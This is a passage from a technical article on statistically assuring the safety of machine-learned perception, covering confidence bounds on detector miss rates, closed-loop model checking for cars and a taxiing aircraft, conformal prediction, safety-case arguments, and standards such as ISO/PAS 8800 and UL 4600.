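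If the assessor can defend a lower limit for each kind of error, confidence can recover after an error, but only slowly. In one example, both limits are 10⁻¹⁵, and the classifier makes its first error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. It then needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type of the error and treats all errors alike would ask for about a thousandth of that number.

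When logs record only the total number of errors, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible division of the errors into types and, to be safe, using the lowest result. Two errors, for example, could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each.

These numbers are more useful as a warning than as test plans, since no one will log 10¹³ adjudicated decisions. They show that a claim can look conservative and still depend on a detail nobody recorded, and that a conservative result can depend heavily on a limit such as 10⁻¹⁵, for which there is hardly any direct evidence.

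### Dividing the inputs into small cells

Prior evidence can also come from the classifier's behaviour on slightly altered inputs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Zhao and colleagues combine this evidence with an operational profile. The model divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. If *O*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input from that cell, then

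misclassification rate = Σ *O*ᵢλᵢ.

If a cell is small enough, every image in it has the same correct answer, so one label can serve for the whole cell. Developers can label one image of a pedestrian, generate a million versions with small changes in brightness or position, and count how often the detector misses the pedestrian. This takes computing time but no further labelling. For some cells, they may be able to prove mathematically that the detector's answer never changes.

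The classifier must be correct as well as stable, because a detector that outputs "clear road" for every version of the pedestrian is perfectly robust in that cell but always wrong.

Suppose the developers have tested cells that cover 99.9% of encounters:

| Cells | Share of encounters | Miss rate within the cells | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, tested | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
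| Night, tested | 9.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Not tested | 0.1% | Unknown, at most 1 | At most 10⁻³ |

The tested cells together contribute 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, just within the target of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The untested cells could contribute 500 times the target. To ignore them, the developers would have to show that almost no encounters fall outside the tested cells. By the rule of three, bounding the share that falls outside at 2 × 10⁻⁶ again takes 1.5 million random encounters, all inside the tested cells. These encounters don't need full labels if software can assign them to cells, but someone still has to record them and find the pedestrians in them.

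For camera images, there are also far too many cells. Splitting each pixel's brightness range in two gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰, for a ten-by-ten-pixel image. Nearly every new image would fall in a cell with no earlier images. Developers can instead describe images by a few features, such as distance, brightness and the pedestrian's height, but then each cell contains very different images, and one labelled image and its altered copies no longer represent them all.

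The model therefore holds only if each cell has a single correct answer, the estimated operational profile is accurate even for rare cells, and the altered images resemble the real ones in the same cell. The last condition is especially hard to check. A detector that correctly handles a million copies of a photograph, each with slightly different brightness, may still fail when the same pedestrian turns sideways or opens an umbrella.

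## Carrying the error bounds into a probability that the vehicle is safe

Bounding the probability of a crash takes more than a bound on the detector's miss rate, because a car takes many images as it approaches a pedestrian and can usually make up for a miss in one of them. The earlier formula for harm per hour accounted for this with a single assumed factor, the probability of harm given a miss. Engineers can instead calculate the crash probability from a model of the whole loop, in which the camera takes an image, the detector classifies it, the controller sets the brakes, and the car moves before the camera takes the next image.

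### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to every other state in a single time step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. For a car, a state might be "40 metres from the pedestrian, travelling at 10 metres per second".

Once the detector has produced an output, the controller's rules and the laws of motion determine the next state. The detector is the only source of randomness, and the confusion matrix gives the probability of each output. The probability of moving from one state to another is therefore the sum of the matrix entries for all outputs that lead to that move.

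*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* works this out for a car on a road of 65 cells. A pedestrian stands on the pavement beside cell 57, and the car must stop in cell 56. The car can change its speed by at most one cell per step.

| Classifier's output | Probability if a pedestrian is there | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|
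| Pedestrian | 10/15 | Slow down and stop in cell 56 |
| Other object | 2/15 | Slow down to one cell per step and drive on |
| Empty | 3/15 | Speed up to the maximum |

A car that starts at ten cells per step, its top speed, has just enough room if it slows down in each of the next ten steps. In the first nine, both "pedestrian" and "other object" make it slow down, with a total probability of 12/15. In the last, only "pedestrian" brings it to a halt. The probability that it stops in time is therefore

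(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089,

or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) So a classifier that recognises the pedestrian in two images out of three stops this car less than one time in ten. At lower speeds the car has more chances to recover from an error, and it stops more often.

A probabilistic model checker is a program that does this calculation for all routes through the model at once. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never comes within five metres of the obstacle". To find the probability of a crash, the program assigns 1 to every crash state and 0 to every state in which the car has stopped safely. The other states follow from

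P(crash from *s*) = Σ P(*s* → *s*′) · P(crash from *s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′.

Such a model can also show how changing the classifier's threshold affects the vehicle's behaviour. In the pavement example, a classifier with fewer misses and more false alarms made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop beside an empty pavement.

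### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the line and which way it is heading. The model sorts the distance into five positions and the heading into three. A test on 11,108 images gave a confusion matrix for each. This is the one for the heading:

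| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The published transition probabilities are enough to follow the plane's likeliest route off the taxiway:

1. The plane is on the centre line and heading straight. The network misreads the image, usually as "left", and the controller turns right. This has a probability of 26.6%.
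2. The plane is now right of the line and heading right. With a probability of 19.9%, the controller goes straight on instead of turning back.
3. The plane is far to the right and still heading right. With a probability of 17.2%, the controller again goes straight on, and the plane leaves the taxiway.

The product is 0.9%, which accounts for almost all of the probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps. The model checker PRISM can analyze 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

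The matrix also shows developers where to improve the network. The network misclassifies right headings much more often than left ones, perhaps because of the camera's position, and the vehicle is most likely to leave the taxiway on the right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The system takes another image after each rejection and aborts after ten in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and the network read the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. The calculated probabilities of leaving the taxiway or turning too far fell.

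If each image is rejected independently with a probability of 18%, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about one in 30 million. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too. The plane would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

### Why observed rates are not enough

Both models treat observed rates as the true ones, and a closed loop can greatly magnify any error in those rates. Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses an obstacle in ten images in a row, and the detector missed 50 of 100 test images. The observed rate gives a crash probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. But the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 40% to 60%, which gives crash probabilities from 0.01% to 0.6%.

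Errors that never occurred in the test are a worse problem, because the model assigns them zero probability. In the TaxiNet test, the network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.14% on that error. This error can make the controller turn the plane further left, which immediately violates its heading limit. For a plane just left of the line and heading left, using the upper bound instead of zero raises the probability of this failure in the next step from 0.004% to about 0.09%.

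Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the two safety properties. Within a two-hour limit, it could not go beyond a horizon of four steps, and they had to leave out unobserved transitions to get that far.

They found that including these transitions made very little difference in a smaller example. The same is plausible for TaxiNet, because errors on the right-hand side account for nearly all of its risk. For a better network, whose dangerous errors are all rare, the omitted transitions could account for most of the risk.

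### Replacing each probability with an interval

Cleaveland and colleagues put the confidence intervals into the model by using an interval Markov decision process. Unlike a Markov chain, it lets each transition probability lie anywhere within a range, and it can allow several next states without assigning them probabilities. For example, a car recorded only as "30 to 35 metres away" might be in either of two distance ranges after the next step. The model checker calculates the lowest and highest probability of safety over all these possibilities.

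For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into a set *S* of bins.
2. Count the detections in each bin and compute a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability at confidence 1 − α/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of bins. By the union bound, all the intervals hold at once with confidence of at least 1 − α.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes within the bin. To do this, fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to the detections at all distances. Measure how much the curve changes from one end of the bin to the other, then subtract that amount from the lower limit and add it to the upper one.
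4. Combine the intervals with a model of the car and its controller, and run the model checker.

The third step is needed because the Clopper–Pearson interval covers only the average detection probability in the bin. If a detector finds 62% of obstacles at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, an interval around 50% may contain neither value. Adding the full change on both sides is cautious, but half the change might not be enough because the average can lie close to either end of the range.

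In the last step, the model checker chooses the least favourable detection probability *p* for each state. If *l* and *u* are the limits of the widened interval, the highest crash probability from that state is

max over *p* in [*l*, *u*] of [*p* · P(crash after a detection) + (1 − *p*) · P(crash after a miss)].

If a miss is more dangerous than a detection, the maximum is at *p* = *l*.

### Choosing the width of the bins

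Narrow bins lead to wide Clopper–Pearson intervals, as the first section explained, but wide bins need more widening for the changes within them.

The simulated detector in Cleaveland and colleagues' first experiment shows the effect. It detects the obstacle in 92% of images at 10 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres. Suppose developers have 5,000 images spread evenly over a 50-metre range and want 95% confidence overall. For the bin centred on 35 metres, with half of the images showing a detection, the steps give:

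| Bin width | Images in the bin | Confidence level | Interval from the data | Change within the bin | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 99% | 46–54% | 24 points | 21–79% |
| 5 m | 500 | 99.5% | 44–56% | 12 points | 31–69% |
| 2 m | 200 | 99.8% | 39–61% | 5 points | 34–66% |
| 1 m | 100 | 99.9% | 34–66% | 2.5 points | 31–69% |

The best of these widths is 2 metres. With more images, narrower bins would be better, but they add states to the model, which makes it slower to check.

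Distance is only one of the conditions that affect detection. If the developers also sorted the images into ten levels of brightness, each bin would hold, on average, a tenth as many images. The method therefore suits a system affected by a few well-understood conditions better than a camera in ordinary traffic.

### The simulated braking tests

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on an emergency braking system that must stop a car at least five metres from a stationary obstacle. At each step, the system chooses no, light or full braking, and it never brakes without a detection.

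In the first experiment, the researchers set the detection probabilities themselves, so they knew the true values. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The method's range for the probability of safety contained the correct value at every bin width. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. Using 70% of the widening still worked, which suggests that this example did not need the full amount.

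The second experiment used the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detection probabilities, the researchers drove towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away. This produced 181,000 images with known distances. They then let the braking system control the car in another 500 runs, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the probability of a crash, or 30% to 38% for the probability of safety.

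| Model | Did its range contain the true probability of safety? |
|---|---|
| Observed detection rates, no confidence intervals | At no bin width |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only for narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve itself | Not for narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | At every bin width |

The first row is the strongest evidence in the paper against using observed rates, since that model's answer was still wrong with 181,000 images. The success in the last row is less impressive, because the ranges are wide, especially for large bins, and a wide range is more likely to contain the right answer. The test also uses a system that crashes in two runs out of three, so it can't show whether the method is accurate for a car that should crash once in a million approaches.

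### When the guarantee holds

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their range contains the true probability of safety with confidence 1 − α, assuming that the widening is at least as large as the real change within each bin. They report that this assumption largely held in their experiments and leave the theory for later work.

A logistic curve rises or falls steadily, so it can't follow a sudden dip. Suppose a detector finds 90% of obstacles throughout a five-metre bin, except for one metre where a reflection lowers the rate to 20%. The average is 76%. If the Clopper–Pearson interval extends 3 points below that, and is widened by the 8 points that the fitted curve changes across the bin, its lower end is 65%, far above the true minimum of 20%. Narrower bins would help only if they happened to be narrow enough to isolate the dip.

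The intervals also require independent images. In the CARLA test, each run supplied about 360 images, roughly one every 60 centimetres. A five-metre bin would contain about 4,300 images, but they would come from only 500 runs. If all the images from one run in the same bin had the same result, an interval around 50% would have to extend about 7 percentage points to each side instead of 2.5.

Dependence between images is a bigger problem in the Markov model itself, which multiplies the miss probabilities of successive steps. This is correct only if, given the car's state, a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. Real misses often persist (see the section on correlated frames). The confidence intervals can't reveal this persistence, because a bin can have the same detection rate whether the detector occasionally misses each obstacle or always misses some of them.

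The independence assumption can make a small test look far more informative than it is. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 independent test images, so that the 95% upper bound on its miss rate per image is 22%. If misses are independent and a crash requires ten in a row, the probability of a crash per approach is at most 0.22¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The 1,000 images would then seem to be enough to show that the vehicle meets a target of 2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per approach, while a direct test would need 1.5 million approaches without a crash. But if the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every image, the true probability is more than 3,000 times the calculated bound.

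Developers can reduce the problem by including the previous result in the state, so that the model uses separate miss rates after a detection and after a miss. They then have twice as many rates to estimate. The model would still overestimate safety if the probability of another miss kept rising with each consecutive miss.

The 500 controlled runs in CARLA partially check all these assumptions, because they include whatever dependence the simulator produces. But every run used the same obstacle, and the danger comes mainly from differences between obstacles. The vehicle also drove faster in these runs than when the researchers measured the detection rates. On a real road, motion blur at the higher speed could make those rates too high.

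### Checking the model in a new environment

Even a correct model of one environment may be wrong in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore add a comparison with new data:

1. Build an interval model from data collected in the original environment.
2. Use a model checker to find a lower limit on the probability of success.
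3. Collect data in the new environment and use them to update a uniform prior on the perception probabilities in each state.
4. Draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculate the share that falls within the model's intervals.

The share in the last step is the probability that the old model still describes that state. The intended result is a nested statement, such as "with 90% probability, the new environment fits the model, and in that case the vehicle succeeds at least 70% of the time".

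In one case study, a simulated agent crosses a square to reach a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The researchers divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The guaranteed probability of success was at least 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the goal. The other study uses Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must gain momentum to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images. This model had 1,008 tiles with 100 images each, and the guaranteed probability of success was 99.91% from two starting states near the goal and close to top speed.

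These guarantees depend heavily on the size of the tiles. For the waypoint task, halving the side of each tile raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%, although the system had not changed. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse.

To test the comparison with new data, Peper and colleagues shifted the agent's estimates of the waypoint by a constant amount. They summarised the 576 tiles by the median probability that a tile fits the model:

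| Environment | Observed success rate | Median probability of fit |
|---|---|---|
| No shift, four datasets | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Smallest shift reported (2.45 units) | 50.5% | 0% |
| Largest shift reported (3.00 units) | 2.5% | 0% |

The separation is perfect, but the experiment left out the difficult cases. An environment counted as different only if its success rate was clearly outside the model's range of 58% to 100%. The researchers excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them conclusively. Developers would most need a warning about these smaller shifts, since a vehicle whose success rate has fallen from 100% to 60% may still look acceptable in a short trial.

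The median is also a poor basis for a safety claim. Almost half of the tiles, including all those close to an obstacle, could fit the model badly without affecting the median. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data lower the minimum, but even the minimum is too high, because the nested statement requires all the tiles to fit together. If each of 576 tiles fits with 99% probability, independently of the others, the probability that all fit is only 0.3%.

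The original intervals have a similar problem, because the published algorithm divides the permitted error probability among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. With 1,008 tiles and a permitted error of 5%, the expected number of tiles with a wrong interval could be as high as 50. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of bins.

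### Bounding the size of the error

Some perception systems estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, instead of choosing a class. Conformal prediction can bound the size of their errors. Developers measure the error in each of *N* test cases and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The next error exceeds the value at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, with a probability of at most α. With 99 cases and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

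A vehicle makes many estimates during a run, and the error in each one has to stay within its bound. With a separate bound for each of 100 steps, the union bound requires 99.95% confidence per step to give 95% confidence for the whole run, and that takes at least 1,999 test runs. Using only the largest error in each run reduces the minimum to 19 runs, but every step then gets the same bound, which is too loose for most of them.

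Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, instead compute a separate bound for each region of the state space. Suppose a car's distance estimate can be off by 3 metres when an obstacle is far away but by only 20 centimetres when it is within 20 metres. A single bound of 3 metres would be too loose to prove that the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle, but separate bounds might be tight enough. The method chooses the regions with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by combining and altering the best ones. It also divides the permitted error probability among the regions.

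Reachability analysis then calculates, step by step, every state the vehicle could reach if its perception errors stayed within the bounds. If none of these states is a collision, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

Geng and colleagues applied the method to Mountain Car with camera images and to a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, it produced much smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method whose bounds vary by time step. When a set of states covers several regions, the calculation splits into branches, and there can be too many to follow. Geng and colleagues therefore merge overlapping branches, which makes the sets somewhat larger but allows the analysis to finish.

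Unlike the Markov models, this method allows errors within a run to depend on one another in any way, because each run counts as one trial. But with *N* runs, the permitted error α can't be lower than 1/(*N* + 1), so claiming a failure probability as low as 2 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 500,000 runs.

Even with that number, the guarantee holds only on average over repeated sets of test runs. With the minimum of 19 runs for α = 5%, there is a 38% chance that future runs will exceed the bound more than 5% of the time. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 59 runs. For a claim of 2 × 10⁻⁶, it takes 1.5 million runs, as many as a direct test without failures would need.

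This approach handles missed objects poorly, because the position error for an object the detector never reports is effectively infinite. If the detector misses an object in more than 5% of test runs, the 95% bound on position error is also effectively infinite.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use neural networks to predict from the latest camera images the probability that a vehicle will remain safe for a chosen number of frames, for example that a racing car will stay on the track. This requires neither a bound on perception errors nor a model of how the vehicle moves. Conformal calibration then adjusts the predictions so that events with a forecast probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. A vehicle could use these forecasts to slow down before it becomes unsafe, but they do not give developers a crash rate to claim before release,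 because they depend on what the camera has just recorded.

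## Writing and judging the safety argument

A safety argument links each claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The people who judge it usually weren't at the test, so the developers have to write down every choice that affected the result, including those that seemed obvious at the time.

### One claim in full

For the running example, the claim could be: "With 95% confidence, version 4.2 of the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 0.63% of encounters on the city's streets." It relies on these details:

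| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Encounters on the city's public streets from March 2025 to February 2026, by day and night, at up to 50 km/h |
| Trial | One encounter with a pedestrian whom the car would hit unless it reacted |
| Error | No matching report by the last moment at which the car could still stop |
| Matching rule | Reported centre within 0.5 metres of the labelled centre |
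| Detector | Version 4.2 with a threshold of 0.5, frozen before the test |
| Sample | 1,000 encounters from different drives, found in randomly chosen stretches of recording; no drive or place also used for training |
| Labels | Two annotators working separately, a third to settle disagreements, none with access to the detector's output |
| Result | 2 misses, no encounters excluded |
| Method | One-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, sample size fixed in advance |
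| Confidence level | 95% |
| Bound | 0.63% |

The same data give a different bound if the confidence level changes. At 90% confidence the bound would be 0.53%, and at 99% it would be 0.84%.

The claim also needs four supporting claims, each with its own evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The sample represents the population | Sampling log; shares of night, rain and children in the sample and in ordinary driving | The bound applies to a different mix of conditions |
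| The labels are sound | Audit of a random part of the recordings | Five overlooked pedestrians raise the bound to about 1.3% |
| The trials are independent | List of drives and places; number of drives with errors | If forty drives supplied all the encounters, with a correlation of 0.05, the bound is about 1.0% |
| The detector and its conditions have not changed | Record of software and hardware versions; labelled audits in deployment | The bound no longer applies to the system in use |

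Even with all four in place, the claim is far too weak for use in the car. For a miss rate of 0.63%, the earlier formula for harm per hour gives 0.1 × 0.0063 × 0.5, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴ cases of serious harm per hour. That is one case in roughly 3,200 hours, while the regulator in the example accepts one in ten million hours. The developers should state this gap openly in the safety argument, and they then have to find other evidence or restrict the detector's use, for instance to cars with a safety driver.

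### Arguing that the evidence deserves confidence

A diagram of a safety argument typically shows a claim, the evidence below it and a line between them. The line stands for an inference that may be weak. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, mark six such points in an argument about a machine-learned component and require a separate argument for confidence at each:

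1. The assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the vehicle are valid.
2. The performance required of the component is enough for the safety of the whole system.
3. The training process and the choice of model lead to a component that meets its requirements.
4. The training data are sufficient.
5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The results on the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim.

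The confidence bound belongs to the sixth point, and the sampling and labelling to the fifth. The third and fourth matter less for the bound, because a bound from a random sample of unseen trials is valid however the developers trained the network. Good training data make a low miss rate more likely, but the developers still need to test the network.

Burton and colleagues also express the inference from test to claim as a formula: if a measurement on a sample exceeds a set target, then the probability that the component keeps its guarantee exceeds the required level. They offer it as a basis for discussion and leave open how to choose the target. If the trials are random and independent, the Clopper–Pearson method can be used to choose it. Suppose the detector must find at least 99% of pedestrians, and the test has 1,000 encounters. The target is then 99.6%, because the 95% upper confidence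 bound on the miss rate stays below 1% with four misses but not with five. Meeting this target supports the conclusion with 95% confidence, whereas in the formula it is certain.

For the fifth point, Burton and colleagues require test data that represent the real inputs and can also reveal dangerous faults. One sample rarely does both. For example, a fault that affects one encounter in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a representative sample of 1,000 encounters, so developers also need a separate set of hard cases.

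In their case study, Burton and colleagues looked for such a fault inside a small network, SqueezeNet, which they trained on CityPersons, a set of street images with labelled pedestrians. They searched for internal feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body. Ten of these maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the legs were visible, but only in 5% to 25% when the researchers masked the lower half. They take this as a reason to doubt that ordinary test data would expose problems with partly hidden pedestrians. The result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the network misses these pedestrians more often. Maps that respond to legs should become inactive when the legs are hidden, and the network may still recognise the person by the head and shoulders, as it did in the paper's example image. To find out whether the miss rate is higher, the developers would have to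 count misses among pedestrians who are really behind parked cars or pushchairs.

### Putting operating conditions into the calculation

Many safety arguments quantify only the test result and describe their other assumptions in words. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) also quantifies some of those assumptions. In its example, a car must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. The dangerous failure is missing a sign without warning the rest of the car, and its probability must be at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the detector meets this target if it misses fewer than 149.

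That calculation assumes that the car never leaves the conditions covered by the test. Kläs and colleagues drop this assumption and add two kinds of monitor, which gives

P(unsafe) ≤ *t* · (1 − *o* − *d*) + *o* · (1 − *e*),

where

- *t* is the upper bound on the miss rate from the test,
- *o* is the probability that the car is outside its intended conditions,
- *d* is a lower bound on the share of misses that a monitor flags, and
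- *e* is the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects.

Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector misses every sign outside the intended conditions, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside them. The second term therefore contains no miss rate.

They set *o* to 0.05%, an estimate based on where the fleet has driven and how often the design of signs changes. The monitor flags 85 of about 200 misses, which gives a lower bound of 30% for *d*. Half of the out-of-scope use is driving abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99% of that, so *e* is 0.495. Solving for *t* gives the largest bound that the test may produce:

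(0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) = 0.0025

| Evidence in the calculation | Largest acceptable *t* | The same with label errors of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Allowance for out-of-scope use | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor for misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Check of the car's position | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The last column subtracts the full 0.1 percentage points from *t*, on the assumption that every label error hides a miss. For the test alone, this lowers the limit from 149 misses to 64. The 0.1% has to be the share of real signs that the labels omit. If the developers check only the images already labelled as stop signs, they will find wrong labels but none of the overlooked signs.

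The example's numbers are slightly inconsistent. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, the 99.99% bound on the miss rate is about 0.258%, and the formula gives a total of about 0.206%, which fails the target. The developers can get a lower total from the same data by testing the detector and its monitor as one system and counting only the misses where the monitor gave no warning. There are 115 of these, which gives a bound of about 0.160%, or about 0.186% with the out-of-scope term added, and this meets the target. The direct count is tighter because it needs one confidence bound instead of two.

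It also avoids a loss of confidence. If *t* and *d* each come with 99.99% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 99.98% for the result. That loss is negligible, but it can be larger. Zhao and colleagues combine a 95% interval from a simulator with a 95% statement about how closely the simulator matches the road, and get a 90% interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the rate of near-misses. Their 500 road tests, with 17 near-misses, already give an upper limit of 5.0% at 95% confidence, so the 50,000 simulated tests did not lower the upper limit.

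The estimate of *o* has no coverage guarantee, because it rests partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask for a sufficiently pessimistic value. They also advise against giving credit for software that recognises unfamiliar images, because there is no representative set of out-of-scope images to test it on. They still recommend installing the software as a last line of defence.

The worst-case terms are tolerable for a target of 0.2% but not for a very low one. The pedestrian detector's target is 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter. If 0.05% of encounters happened outside the intended conditions, that term alone would be 250 times the target. Developers would then have to either test those conditions and add them to the intended ones, or stop the car from driving in them.

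### What standards and regulators require

In 2019, Burton and colleagues observed that safety standards had no agreed set of methods for evaluating machine learning. Guidance has grown since then, but as of late 2026 none of the four main documents discussed here sets a maximum miss rate, a sample size or a confidence level for machine-learned perception, so the developer has to choose them.

ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires developers to choose an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and to derive test targets from it. The numbers in its worked example are illustrative.

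ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends that standard and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to AI in road vehicles. According to its introduction, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document sets out principles for an argument specific to each project. It has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and an annex of typical performance metrics.

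*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the hardest step for granted, because it assumes someone has already derived error rates from the tolerable risk of the whole vehicle. According to the paper, the existing standards don't make that derivation possible for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in certain conditions and ask a person to take over when needed. The earlier harm calculation gave a fiftyfold range of acceptable miss rates, which suggests how widely the derived error rates could vary.

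UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and describes what it should cover. It sets no pass or fail criteria for performance, so two manufacturers could follow it and arrive at very different targets. An assessor can check whether the developers justified their target and whether the evidence supports it.

Aviation rules for machine learning are still being developed. A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In it, EASA treats representative data and the uncertainty of machine learning as challenges for approval. EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects.

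EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with a proposal that it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of the concept paper, which extends it to operations with no person present. EASA (2026) still listed the new issue as proposed in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

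Some standards set numerical targets for a complete safety function. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives target failure rates for functions that work continuously, such as collision avoidance, and target failure probabilities for functions that work on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. Kläs and colleagues explain that safety standards don't set such targets for software.

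### Whether software can have a failure probability

The reason for this omission is that software fails systematically. A worn relay may work today and fail tomorrow under the same conditions, but a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so a detector that misses an image will miss it again. On this view, a failure probability for software describes nothing real, and engineers should focus on preventing and removing faults.

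The chance of a miss comes from the inputs. Nobody knows which pedestrian the car will meet next, so there is a probability that it will be one the detector misses. The binomial calculation requires only that trials are random draws from a population, so it applies even if the detector is deterministic.

Kläs and colleagues add that systematic faults contribute to the failure rate of the whole system even if nobody estimates how much. Ignoring these faults makes little sense for machine learning, where some almost certainly remain and good methods exist for estimating how often they cause failures. Their position is stronger because an assessor who rejects the estimated failure probability still has to decide whether a detector with known misses may go on the road.

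The objection still matters for how one uses the number. Suppose a shuttle passes the same bus stop every morning, and its detector always misses one passenger who wears the same dark coat each day. The average miss rate may be tiny, but that passenger is in danger every day. Repeating the test with that passenger, or with a second copy of the detector, would add no evidence.

Developers can also use a target as an excuse to leave a known fault alone. If the detector misses everyone with a large umbrella but still meets its target, the statistical claim is still true. Kläs and colleagues therefore want a second argument, that the developers have reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Developers who leave the umbrella fault in place don't meet that requirement if more training images would fix it.

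### Whether 95% is enough for a fatal hazard

A 5% chance of accepting a bad detector seems far too high when a missed detection can kill someone. Kläs and colleagues used a 99.99% confidence level in their example to increase trust in the evidence. This stricter level is practical because an error-free test needs only about three times as many trials as at 95%.

But the 5% applies to a detector exactly at the limit, and much worse detectors are far less likely to pass. In a test that allows no misses and is planned for 95% confidence, a detector with twice the permitted miss rate passes 0.25% of the time, and one with ten times the permitted rate practically never passes. The severity of the hazard should go into the target rate, which directly affects how many people are harmed. The same test results can then support different limits at different confidence levels. For example, 1.5 million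 encounters without a miss support a limit of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% and 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ at 99.99%.

An argument that depends on many bounds needs a higher confidence level for each, as the first section explained. But very high levels can give false security, because they cover only sampling error. In the running example, moving from 95% to 99.99% raises the bound from 0.63% to about 1.4%. Five overlooked pedestrians raise it almost as much. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the labels or the sampling can't reasonably be 99.99% sure of the result. For a single claim with a cautious target, 95% is defensible, and money for further assurance is often better spent on a label audit than on a stricter level.

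### After retraining or a change of sensor

A retrained network is a different detector, even if its design and most of its training data are the same. Zhao and colleagues list software updates as one reason a constant failure rate may be a poor assumption. The safest response is to test the new version on a new random sample, though the old 1,000 encounters can still reveal new faults.

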